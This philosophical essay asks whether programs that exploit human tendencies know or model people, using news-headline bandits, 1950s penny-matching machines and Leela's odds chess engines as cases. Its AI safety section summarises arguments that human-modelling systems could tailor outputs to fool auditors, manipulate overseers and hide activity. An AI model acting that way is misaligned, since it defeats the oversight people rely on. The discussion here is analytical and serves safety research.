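# Ascribing knowledge of human psychology to a system from its exploitative behaviour alone

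## When a system without a human model may still be said to know people

Some computer programs make no statements about people but succeed because of how people think, choose or perceive. Whether such a program knows anything about human psychology, or contains a model of people, is a question in the philosophy of mind. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, where some researchers have proposed building advanced systems that contain no models of people.

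A program that picks headlines for a news site is a simple case. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes one for Yahoo's front page. Editors write a few headlines for the same article, and the program keeps two numbers for each headline, α and β, which both start at 1. Each pair defines a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that starts flat and narrows around the headline's click rate as evidence comes in. When a reader opens the page, the program draws a random number from each headline's curve and shows the headline with the largest draw. Every five minutes it adds the new clicks to α and the new non-clicks to β, and it stops after 48 hours. In a simulation that used real traffic and click rates but simulated the individual readers' clicks, this method gained 3.69% more clicks than Yahoo's existing practice of showing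 all the headlines equally for an hour and then keeping the best one.

Such a program can profit from readers' habits. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 randomised tests in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes; the average click rate was 1.39%. In one test, 0.65% of the readers shown a headline with the words "fake" and "ridiculous" clicked on it, compared with 0.41% for a headline on the same story with "favorite" and "laughed".

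Suppose the Yahoo program had shown those two headlines 10,000 times each and readers had clicked at those rates. It would have counted 65 clicks against 41, and its random draws would then favour the more negative headline about 99 times in 100. Neither paper shows such a program learning to favour negative headlines, so this is an inference from their combined results, though a short one. Nothing in the program refers to negativity, and its only output is a headline. Does it know that bad news attracts readers, or does it only behave as if it did?

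Such programs are common. Kaufman (2016), in *Washington Post Introduces In-House Tool to Optimize Content*, reported that the newspaper had built one called Bandito. The publishing software Arc XP includes a headline tester of the same name. It adds a bonus to the click rates of headlines it has seldom shown, then displays the headline with the highest total (Arc XP, *How Does Content Testing Select a Winner?*).

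### Policy, tendency, exploitation and human model

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Yahoo's engineers wrote part of the headline program's policy (draw, compare, show the largest), and the counts supply the learned part. A tendency is a regularity in how people perceive, learn, choose or react, such as being drawn to negative words.

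A system exploits people's psychological tendencies when it acts in ways that depend on them and so does better against people than it could if they lacked those tendencies. If readers clicked equally often whatever a headline's wording, no policy for choosing headlines could gain anything. The word "exploitation" implies no wrongdoing here. In research on programs like Yahoo's, it has a different technical meaning, which is showing the option with the best record so far instead of trying out the others.

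A human model is whatever in a system carries usable information about how people think, choose or respond. This definition leaves open the difficult question of what counts as usable, because information can be usable for one purpose and useless for another. The headline program's counts carry information about how readers respond to a few particular headlines, usually fewer than four. Every count resets to 1 for the next article, which erases this information.

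A program at Duolingo, the language-learning company, chooses which practice reminder to send to each learner. The company scored the possible messages on the results of about 200 million reminders. Its engineers suspected that a message persuades better when the learner has not seen it lately. They confirmed this in the data, wrote a penalty for recently used messages into the program, and based its timing on the forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. One piece of psychology is therefore in the code because people who understood it put it there, while the rest came from counting which messages led to a finished lesson. Both affect what the program sends, but it is much less clear that both amount to knowledge on the program's part.

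### Stating, containing and acting

People who say that a system "understands people" may mean that it states predictions about them when asked, such as whether readers will click. They may mean that it contains a part that predicts people, even if no one sees the predictions. Or they may mean only that it acts the way someone able to predict people would act. For example, the program shows the more negative headline, which an editor who had read Robertson and colleagues would also choose.

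A program that forecasts survey answers outputs predictions but does not act on them. The headline program outputs no predictions. Whether it contains a predicting part is debatable, because α/(α + β) estimates the chance that the next reader will click, which is a very narrow prediction about people.

A cruder program could do without even this by showing the same headline again after a click and switching to the other after a non-click. It would store only which headline is on the screen. With the click rates above, it would still show the better headline about 50.06% of the time, a tiny benefit from readers' tendencies gained without estimating anything. Successful action therefore does not strictly require a part that makes predictions. How much success a system can have without one is harder to say, and probably depends on the task.

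### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked safety researchers to put more effort into designing artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities across many fields) that works without human models. They use "human model" for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and for models that imitate other aspects of human thought. One of their examples is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a model captures how people judge with limited time and information, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

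The first argument is about audits, and its example is an AGI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the system has no information about human judgement, the fact that a design looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good, because the system couldn't have aimed to make it look good. If the system does have such information, it may have tailored the design to look good to the people who check it.

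Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good and that all good designs look good. If one bad design in twenty also looks good, a design that passes inspection has about a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors like, and half of its bad designs look good, the chance falls to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student preparing from past tests instead of studying the material.

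Their second argument concerns bugs, since developers with a sound theory of safe AI may still implement it wrongly. A system with a good psychological model can infer what mistakes people will make and how they will react, which makes it easier to break into secured computers, hide activity and manipulate overseers. Human modelling, in their words, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They also mention, with less weight, that detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer, or might behave as agents with their own aims.

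Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the audit problem can remain even when human models are left out. When an audit turns up a strange design, the developers reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many versions, this favours systems whose outputs fool the auditors, even if no single version holds any information about auditors. They call this outer-loop optimisation, in contrast to in-loop optimisation, where the system itself searches for outputs that people will approve of. They consider the outer loop less worrying because its pressure is weaker and applies less often. That seems right for a few rounds of debugging, but it is less reassuring when developers adjust a product every day in response to millions of users.

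They also concede that human models are hard to keep out. A transit system is for people, so its designer can hardly avoid using information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever composed them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, went further in a comment on the post. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of goals or behaviours a system might have, and that the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information, he argued, understands people very well and can therefore model them, though the models could be implicit. He thought researchers should expect human models in useful systems and work out how to deal with them.

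Engineers could omit a human model if it had to be a separate component. But if the model can be implicit, spread through an entire policy, they need a criterion for deciding whether it is there.

Garrabrant and Shah returned to the subject in a conversation published in August 2021. Shah wanted to rate human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, and held that a system's rating depends mostly on its task, with sales and marketing requiring a great deal of human modelling and physics very little. He also warned that a physics system with goals of its own might have reason to learn about people quickly once it was far more capable than they were. Garrabrant's main concern had become oversight. He thought that developers might learn to distinguish a system that reasons about physics from one that reasons about people, but saw little hope of distinguishing legitimate reasoning about people from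 manipulation.

Shah acknowledged that feedback on how a system reaches its answers brings in more information about people than feedback on the answers alone, which he said he had not appreciated before. A listener then objected that mutual information was too weak a test for human modelling. Garrabrant replied that he had never meant it as the test, and that nobody had yet invented the right concept.

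### The dilemma

Without that concept, a proposal to exclude human models runs into trouble whichever way one settles the question about the headline program.

If exploiting people is enough for a system to have a human model, then the headline program has one, and so does any system optimised against people's responses, including one that merely survived many rounds of human audit. A ban on human models would then cover almost everything that developers improve by watching how people react.

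Suppose instead that a human model requires something beyond exploitation, such as a distinct part that predicts people. Then inspectors could truthfully certify a system as free of human models, and the system could still manipulate its users.

Shah's scale makes the choice less stark, but anyone who applies it still has to decide what it measures. The two arguments against human models also require different things. The argument about audits requires only that human judgement has shaped the outputs, whether or not anything inside the system could properly be called a model. The argument about manipulation concerns information that a system can reuse for new purposes. The headline program is harmless by that standard, because its counts for one article don't help it with the next article, let alone with deceiving an engineer.

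### Criteria for ascribing knowledge

Ascription means saying that a system knows, believes or wants something. Under the behaviourist criterion, a system knows something if it is disposed to act successfully in the ways that such knowledge would produce, regardless of what goes on inside it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached ascription through prediction. We take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the design stance, we instead predict its behaviour from what its parts were built or evolved to do, without referring to beliefs or desires.

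Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrates the design and intentional stances with a chess-playing computer made entirely of cells on a grid that switch on and off by one simple rule. From the design stance, an observer treats the grid as a machine with symbols and internal states and works out its next state. From the intentional stance, the observer asks which move a player who wanted checkmate would make. The intentional stance is far quicker, but it fails whenever the program plays badly.

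A real pattern, in Dennett's sense, is a regularity that lets someone describe data in fewer bits than a list of every item would take. He proposed that beliefs are real in the way such patterns are. He also argued that a system can follow a good rule without representing it anywhere, as birds' wings respect the principles of aerodynamics.

The triviality objection is that a criterion credits so many systems with knowledge of people that the ascription is uninformative. A slot machine's payout schedule keeps gamblers in their seats, for instance, but few people would conclude that the machine understands gamblers. One reply is to require more than success, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett did with his unity condition, which allows beliefs to be ascribed only if they group together behaviour that no simpler description unites.

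## Penny-matching machines that beat people by their habits

The headline program outputs only headlines, so it is debatable whether it predicts anything. Two machines that engineers at Bell Laboratories built in the early 1950s are easier to judge, because each move in the game they played amounts to a prediction.

In each round of matching pennies, both players secretly choose heads or tails. Here the machine wins if the choices match, and the person wins if they differ. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, note that the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. At this equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds, independently in every round. If either of them does this, both can expect to win half the time. Any lasting advantage a machine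 has over people is therefore exploitation, because it depends on their failure to choose this way.

### How the machines played

David Hagelbarger built the first machine from relays (electrically operated switches). The abstract of his *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents the machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which might be useful to the telephone industry because its many customers had changing needs. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays.

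Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the central part of Shannon's memo. His machine distinguishes eight situations by three facts about the last two rounds: whether the player won the earlier round, whether the player then repeated that choice or changed it, and whether the player won the later round. In each situation, the player may next repeat or change. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rewrote both machines as computer programs. In their version of Shannon's machine, two bits for each situation record what the player did the last two times it arose. A round then goes as follows:

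1. The machine looks up the current situation.
2. If the player did the same thing on both recorded occasions, the machine assumes that the player will do it again and makes the choice that would match.
3. If the two occasions differ, or no pattern exists yet, the machine chooses at random.
4. After the round, the player's latest action replaces the older of the two records.

Suppose the player has just lost with tails, changed to heads and won. If the player repeated the winning choice the last two times this happened, the machine chooses heads. If the player repeated once and changed once, it chooses at random. The whole memory takes up 16 bits.

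Hagelbarger's machine also distinguishes eight situations, but defines them by its own wins and choices. For each situation it keeps a counter between −3 and +3, which goes up by one when repeating its last choice would have won and down by one when changing would have won. It also records whether it won the last two rounds it played in that situation. After two wins it follows the counter, after one win it follows the counter with odds of three to one, and after two losses it chooses at random.

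Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3%) against people, according to Tian and colleagues. The advantage is small, but a result this far above half would have had a probability of less than one in ten billion if the machine's choices had been unrelated to the players' choices. The record for Shannon's machine is less exact. A book review in the South China Morning Post says that it "beat all comers".

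The engineers also connected the two machines to each other for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest with their programs, Shannon's won all ten games of 200 rounds, by 112.8 to 87.2 on average. So the method works against any opponent with suitable regularities, human or not. The designers used their knowledge of people to choose the situations, since they expected players to react to winning and losing. The machines learn a particular player's habits only during play.

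### How much one habit is worth

Suppose a player chooses at random except in one situation, which arises in a quarter of the rounds, where they repeat their last choice 70% of the time. A machine that always bets on repetition in that situation wins 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 55% of all rounds.

Shannon's machine would do slightly worse, because it uses only two past occasions. There is a 0.49 chance that both were repetitions, in which case the machine wins 70% of the time, and a 0.09 chance that both were changes, in which case it wins only 30% of the time. Otherwise it chooses at random. Its win rate is therefore 58% in that situation and 52% overall. Tracking one habit imperfectly is enough to produce an advantage not far below the one in Hagelbarger's figures.

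*Electronic mind reader* (2009), a blog post about Shannon's memo, reports that a player who knows how the machine works can beat it by three to one at best. The player repeats a behaviour until the machine is set to follow it, and then does the opposite. In each situation, the player is certain to win every second time and has an even chance the other times, which gives 75% overall. Few people could do this in their heads, because it requires keeping track of the machine's entire memory. But the machine cannot detect that an opponent has worked out its method, whereas a human player would soon suspect it.

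The same post quotes Shannon's remark that his machine came closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to the mathematician John von Neumann's. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins at a guessing game by judging how cunning his opponent is. He reasons that a simpleton who has just won will switch, while a slightly cleverer boy will think of switching but decide that it is too obvious. Shannon's machine makes no such judgement, but the program that Tian and colleagues wrote comes close. It models people as reasoning to different depths. The shallowest players expect the opponent to repeat the last choice, and players at each deeper level choose the best response to the level below. The program estimates a player's level and how it shifts after wins and losses. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers. In any single round, however, every level predicts either that the player will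 repeat or that the player will change, and these are the only two things that Shannon's machine records.

### A move that is also a guess

Boing Boing describes Shannon's machine as secretly predicting which way a person will push a lever, while in the memo it quotes, the machine chooses a "move". Both words fit the same signal because the machine wins by matching, so when the evidence suggests the person will choose heads, its best move is also heads. The program by Tian and colleagues wins by differing, so its move is always the opposite of its prediction, and one extra step converts one into the other.

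Replacing a label that reads "guess" with one that reads "move" would leave every relay in the machine as it was, so it is hard to see how the change could affect what the machine knows. Anyone who credits the machine with knowledge of the player because it announces a guess should therefore say the same when it merely plays. It is also consistent to deny knowledge in both cases, but the answer should not depend on whether the machine states its prediction.

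The argument relies on each of the two moves in this game being best against exactly one prediction. Most actions reveal less. When the headline program shows one of four headlines, an observer cannot infer from this choice what click rate the program expects, or whether it expects one at all.

The machines' memories can be relabelled in a similar way. Hagelbarger's machine stores what it should play and Shannon's stores what the player does. Only Shannon's looks like a record about a person, but each can be translated into the other. If Hagelbarger's machine won the last round, it and the player made the same choice, so "repeating would have won" means that the player repeated. If it lost, they made opposite choices, so the same entry means that the player changed. The eight situations translate in the same way. An inspector who knows the rules can therefore read the player's habits from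 a memory that seems to be only about the machine's own moves.

### Ryle on knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument for locating knowledge in what someone is disposed to do. He concluded that knowing how to do something consists in being disposed to do it well, rather than in knowing truths about it. He was attacking the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers some rule or truth and then applies it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing it well required considering a further rule, nobody could ever begin.

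A disposition concerns what would happen as well as what does happen. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Ryle treated belief similarly. Someone who believes the ice is thin will tend to skate warily, warn others, and object when a friend calls it safe. The behaviourist criterion extends this to any system. By this criterion, a system knows that a player repeats after winning if it would act in ways appropriate to such a player across a range of circumstances, and would act differently if the player had a different habit.

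The second half of that condition excludes lucky success. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes an American radio programme of 1937 that invited listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy. The majority guess was right so often that the sponsor claimed astronomical odds against coincidence. The psychologist Louis Goodfellow showed that listeners favoured the same few patterns every week, whatever the programme transmitted, and that ten of the fifteen sequences happened to fit those patterns. Listeners would have made the same guesses if the sequences had been different, so they knew nothing about the sequences. Shannon's machine differs because a player with other habits would have left different bits in its memory.

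Whether the machine meets the rest of the criterion depends on how wide the range of circumstances must be. Shannon (1953), in *Computers and Automata*, suggested that a machine is learning if its success on a chosen measure tends to increase over time in some class of environments, and that the breadth and complexity of the class show how much it can learn. By that standard his machine learns, but only to play one game against opponents whose habits fit its eight situations.

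The criterion by which Shannon's machine counts as having knowledge derives from Ryle, but his own standard was stricter. He distinguished simple habits, which show themselves in one kind of action, from intelligent capacities, which show themselves in many. He also held that intelligent performance changes in the light of earlier performance, which counts in the machine's favour. But a person who knew that an opponent repeats after winning could mention it to a friend, raise the stakes, or try the same idea at rock-paper-scissors, and the machine can do none of these things. Ryle also observed that nobody calls a clock intelligent for keeping good time, because it conforms to a standard without applying one, and he would probably have said the same of the machine's relays.

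### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that "she knows how to get there" has the same grammatical form as "she knows when to get there", which reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, a person knows how to do something if they know that some particular way is a way to do it, and they think of that way in practical terms, which involves having suitable dispositions. Someone who watches a cyclist and thinks "that is a way for me to ride" may still not know how to ride.

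Stanley and Williamson rejected Ryle's regress argument because people can use a fact without first separately considering it, as when they turn a doorknob without telling themselves how doors work. They also denied that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it, since a ski instructor can know how to do a jump that she can't do herself.

On Ryle's account, the machine could know how to beat a player without knowing any facts. Stanley and Williamson's account rules this out, because it treats knowing how to win as knowing that something is a way to win. A machine that can't know facts therefore can't know how to win. They also limit know-how to intentional action, so winning a fair lottery doesn't show that someone knows how to win lotteries. The machine doesn't win by that sort of luck, but calling its success intentional assumes much of what is in dispute.

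Even if the machine knows a fact, that fact need not be about the player. It may be only that repeating the last move wins in this situation, which a person following instructions from Hagelbarger's counters could know without realising that there was an opponent. The rules of the game connect this fact to one about the player's habits, but neither machine contains those rules in a form it could use to infer one from the other. This weakens the lesson of the translation between the two memories. An inspector can translate and so can use the information, but it doesn't follow that the machine can use it for anything except choosing its next move.

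### Moving the machine to another player

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on an AI safety forum, Flint (2021) asks how to test whether knowledge is building up in some part of a physical system. In one post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint considers defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. To make this precise, Flint proposes moving a system to a different environment partway through its task. Under this definition, if the system then does worse than if it had started there, it had accumulated knowledge of the first environment. The size of the loss, over many similar environments, measures how much knowledge it had accumulated.

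Flint's example is a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns. If someone swapped a right turn for a left at the last moment, the kart would handle the left turn badly because it had already committed to turning right. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap would make no difference to it, so by this test it has accumulated no knowledge. Adding a recorder that stores all the simpler kart's sensor data would not change this result, even though the recordings would contain a great deal of information about the track.

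Shannon's machine passes the test. Suppose it plays for a while against Ann, who repeats 70% of the time in one situation, and then against Bob, who changes 70% of the time in that situation. The first time the situation arises with Bob, the machine has a 42% chance of winning, compared with 58% for a machine that has played Bob from the start. The second time, its chance is 50%, and by the third, Bob's behaviour has replaced all of Ann's in its memory. The machine had a little knowledge of Ann in Flint's sense, but that knowledge lasted for only two more occurrences of the situation.

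A machine with a fixed strategy plays a list of moves that someone wrote in advance. Goodfellow asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to invent a sequence of heads and tails, and Poundstone reports that 78% of them began with heads. They weren't playing against anyone, and players might behave differently. If they don't, a machine that always opens with heads will win 78% of first rounds, exploiting a human tendency far more effectively than Shannon's machine does. Yet its moves don't change when it switches from one person to another, and even against people who preferred tails, it would do no worse than if it had played them from the start. By Flint's test, it therefore has no knowledge at all.

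Strictly, this is not an error, because the test is for knowledge that a system accumulates, and the fixed machine accumulates none. Its advantage comes from its designer, who studied people's first choices and wired it accordingly. The survey and the machine together would pass if the comparison started with the survey and asked what would have happened had the designer studied people who preferred tails. But then we would no longer be finding the knowledge by watching the finished machine. The difficulty is greatest for tendencies that nearly everyone shares, because moving a system from one person to another shows only what it has learned about their differences.

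The test may also be too easy to pass. A shoe that has moulded to one person's foot fits a second person worse than a shoe the second person has worn from new. The moulded shoe seems to pass for the same reason as Shannon's machine, but few people would say that it knows anything about feet.

### Knowledge that nobody uses

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* ends with a counterexample to its own definition. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so by that definition there was no knowledge. But anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen the map taking shape, and Flint thought it strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

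A reader objected that the same could be said of the go-kart's recorder, since someone could retrieve its recordings too. The reader suggested that the real difference is how much computation a person needs before the contents can guide a decision. A map is nearly ready to use, while someone still has to work out the shape of the track from raw sensor data. Similarly, if someone switches off Shannon's penny-matching machine after a game, its relays could still show what the player last did in each situation. A complete log of the rounds would contain this and more, but someone would have to sort it by situation first.

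Flint wanted to count unused knowledge for a practical reason. In reply to another reader, he wrote that if he learned his robot vacuum was building a model of human psychology, he would be concerned whether or not it acted on that model. He connected this with detecting deception in machine-learned systems. Someone inspecting such a system would want to find the model before the system used it, but under a definition based on successful action, they couldn't identify it as knowledge until afterwards.

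## Chess engines that beat people from losing positions

A chess program can contain a model of people even if its moves give little sign of it. Maia and the odds engines of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, both output only moves. Maia's developers trained it to play the move that a person would play. The odds engines start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and still beat strong players.

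Maia's move is also its prediction of what a human player would do in the same position. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the first version consisted of nine neural networks, one for each band of playing strength, each trained on 12 million human games. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia picks the exact human move up to 53% of the time. The ordinary version of Leela manages about 43% and Stockfish, another leading engine, about 38%, though neither was designed to predict people. Those two engines often match human moves because people often play good moves, so only Maia's lead of 10 to 15 percentage points suggests that it has captured something about people rather than about chess.

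The developers' accounts show that the odds engines do predict people, at least to some extent, although they look like the reverse case, in which a program beats people without predicting them at all.

### How the developers trained the odds engines

For the first year the project used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine play as though its opponent were weaker. Results worsened as more pieces came off the board. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network sometimes seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still there. Volunteers therefore trained special networks. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training games at knight odds against an engine "emulating strong human play".

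The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games against networks trained on human games. At first these opponents included two versions of Maia. The two sides never swapped colours. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, adds in the same discussion that the network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so that the engine can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

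So the odds engine contains a part that predicts people, although it never displays the predictions. Someone who classified these programs by their outputs would have recognized that Maia has a human model but missed the one in the odds engine.

The predictions affect play through the search, in which the engine explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, an ordinary search tries the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result found so far after that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has seldom tried:

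U = c × P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

Here c is a constant and P is the probability that the network assigns to the move before any search. An ordinary search applies this rule to both sides, so it concentrates on the opponent's best replies as the tries accumulate. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes the rule for the opponent only. After a set number of tries in a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes each reply's share of the tries. From then on it draws replies at random in those proportions, even if some turn out to be blunders. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, gives the limit for queen odds as 40 tries, which he estimates to be the level of an opponent with an even chance.

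### The results

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge in which the engine played without its queen and the opponent without one knight. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong titled players, who had about three minutes for the whole game. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and more than 400 further games followed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with an international blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

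At rook odds, Leela Chess Zero won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to the engine 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine moved at blitz speed. The engine won nine games against titled players, drew five and lost three. The event's estimates put its performance rating at rook odds at 2909 in blitz, but only 2321 in slow games.

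### Winning and exploiting

None of these scores proves that the engine exploits anyone. With perfect play, the side with an extra rook should win, so each of Leela's victories required human mistakes. But an ordinary engine also profits from mistakes, even if it always plays the move that is best against the best reply. Such an engine would have chosen the same moves against an opponent who never erred, so its choices don't depend on people's tendencies.

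Suppose an engine in a bad position has two moves. The safe move scores 10% against anyone. The other move sets a trap that scores 0% against a perfect opponent but 60% against people, because six in ten of them miss the refutation. An engine that expects perfect replies will play the safe move. Playing the trap is evidence of exploitation, because the trap is the better choice only against opponents who make this mistake. The choice alone would not reveal whether the engine expected 15% or 60% of opponents to fall for the trap, because it is worth playing whenever more than 10% will.

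An engine may also play the trap because it has overlooked the refutation. The search helps to distinguish the two cases. Suppose that after 40 tries, the search has tried the natural but losing reply 24 times and the refutation 16 times. An ordinary search keeps going, shifts its tries towards the refutation, and lowers the trap's value towards 0%. Joshi's search freezes the shares at 60% and 40%, values the trap at 60%, and plays it despite having found the refutation. With the limit set to infinity, Joshi's search becomes the ordinary one, so this one number can determine which move the engine plays.

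Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, the engine wins less often when it searches 20,000 positions than when it searches 800, although deeper search normally makes an engine stronger. Its play becomes more like that of the best engines in normal chess, which do worse when giving odds. For this reason, the developers had previously limited the search at queen odds to about 800 positions. With Joshi's search, the engine uses the extra positions to find moves that work against an imperfect opponent, and its win rate keeps rising.

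Joshi reports that the change also gained the engines about 150 rating points against people online, so the results in the table are unlikely to be peculiar to one test opponent. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from specifically human habits, because the frozen shares reflect both the network's predictions, which come from human-like play, and the effect of stopping a search early, which would weaken any player.

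The engine's moves fit this explanation. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a player's post on Lichess, shows the engine retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that few people have experience with. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed of an earlier version that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves.

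### The intentional stance

People who write about these engines soon attribute beliefs to them. According to the report on the Jerusalem event, Leela "assumes" that its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the odds, and so often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes well for the human. According to the Lichess post, people are uncomfortable in strange pawn structures, and "Leela knows that too". On Dennett's account, such statements can be literally true if they help us predict the engine well enough.

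*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that summarises Dennett's "True Believers", sets out his procedure for taking the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat a system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a first approximation, it ought to believe the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The observer works out its desires in a similar way, then predicts that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy them. Dennett also describes a design stance and a physical stance. In the physical stance, the observer predicts a system's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of nature. This works for everything in principle, but nobody could use it to predict a chess computer's next move.

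Dennett holds that having beliefs just is being reliably predictable in this way, so he rejects the further question of whether such a system *really* has them. He accepts that even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way. But very little ties the thermostat's states to temperature. If someone connected the same mechanism to a water tank, the state that meant "too cold" would mean "too empty". The counters in the headline program could likewise count successes of any kind. The odds network would be much harder to reassign, because its weights fit the replies that human-like players make in particular chess positions.

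An observer can test the stance by predicting whether the engine will play the safe move or the trap. An observer who credits the engine only with a desire to win and a perfect understanding of chess will predict the safe move. The engine actually plays the trap, which the observer can predict by also crediting it with a belief that the opponent will probably miss the refutation.

Dennett's rule also requires the intentional stance to predict better than the design stance. For most moves it does, since no spectator can work through 20,000 positions. But the design stance is better at predicting the engine's failures. One of its regular opponents noticed that it sometimes blundered straight out of the opening, and Kaufman thought the 40-try limit was the likely cause. The intentional stance gives no reason to expect those blunders. A spectator could also predict fairly well with a rule of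 thumb that mentions no beliefs, such as "when behind, it avoids exchanges". The ascription has to outperform that rule too, for example by predicting which exchanges the engine will accept because they set a trap.

### A queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example on this subject comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), where he recalls a chess programmer who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing the program explicitly represented amounted to "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from its other calculations. Dennett took this to show that we can correctly ascribe a belief to a system even if that belief is not written anywhere in it.

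The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the mind, replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He granted that a system can follow rules its makers built into it, but argued that a belief can cause behaviour only if something in the system represents the belief's content. If nothing in the chess program represents the thought about the queen, that thought can't cause the program to move its queen, and the programmer has only described how the program tends to play.

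Dennett can reply that he was claiming only that there is a pattern in the behaviour, and that doubts about whether a matching pattern inside the system produces it don't count against that claim. This is a fair defence of ascribing the belief, but it leaves open whether the system contains anything matching the belief that an inspector could find and remove.

By Fodor's criterion, the odds engine appears to represent forecasts about particular positions, but not the general psychology that a commentator would extract from them. When the search freezes the shares for a position, it stores a record that the opponent will play one reply 24 times in 40 and another 16 times. This record seems to count as a genuine representation because it is explicit, concerns what the opponent will do, and helps to cause the engine's move. The general claim that people are uncomfortable in strange pawn structures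 is only implicit in the network's weights. No stored record corresponds to it, just as none corresponded to the thought about the queen.

Even the forecasts may not be about people as such. The developers trained the network with White as the stronger side, so it has learned how Black tends to reply. Kaufman cites a survey in which opponents needed a rating of 2767 to break even against the queen-odds engine when it had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. Some of this gap comes from the advantage of moving first, but Kaufman also attributes some of it to the training. A person who understood human weaknesses would understand them equally well when playing either colour.

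### Stich on rationality

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stephen Stich objects to the assumption that a believer is rational. He notes that an ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and never hold contradictory ones, but people don't meet this standard. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich argues that if we may ascribe only the beliefs an agent ought to have, we can no longer describe such ordinary mistakes.

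Chess gives a rough measure of how poorly ideal rationality predicts human play. Stockfish comes close to an ideally rational player, but its moves match human moves much less often than Maia's do. Similarly, in Joshi's table, a deep search that assumes ideal replies does badly at queen odds.

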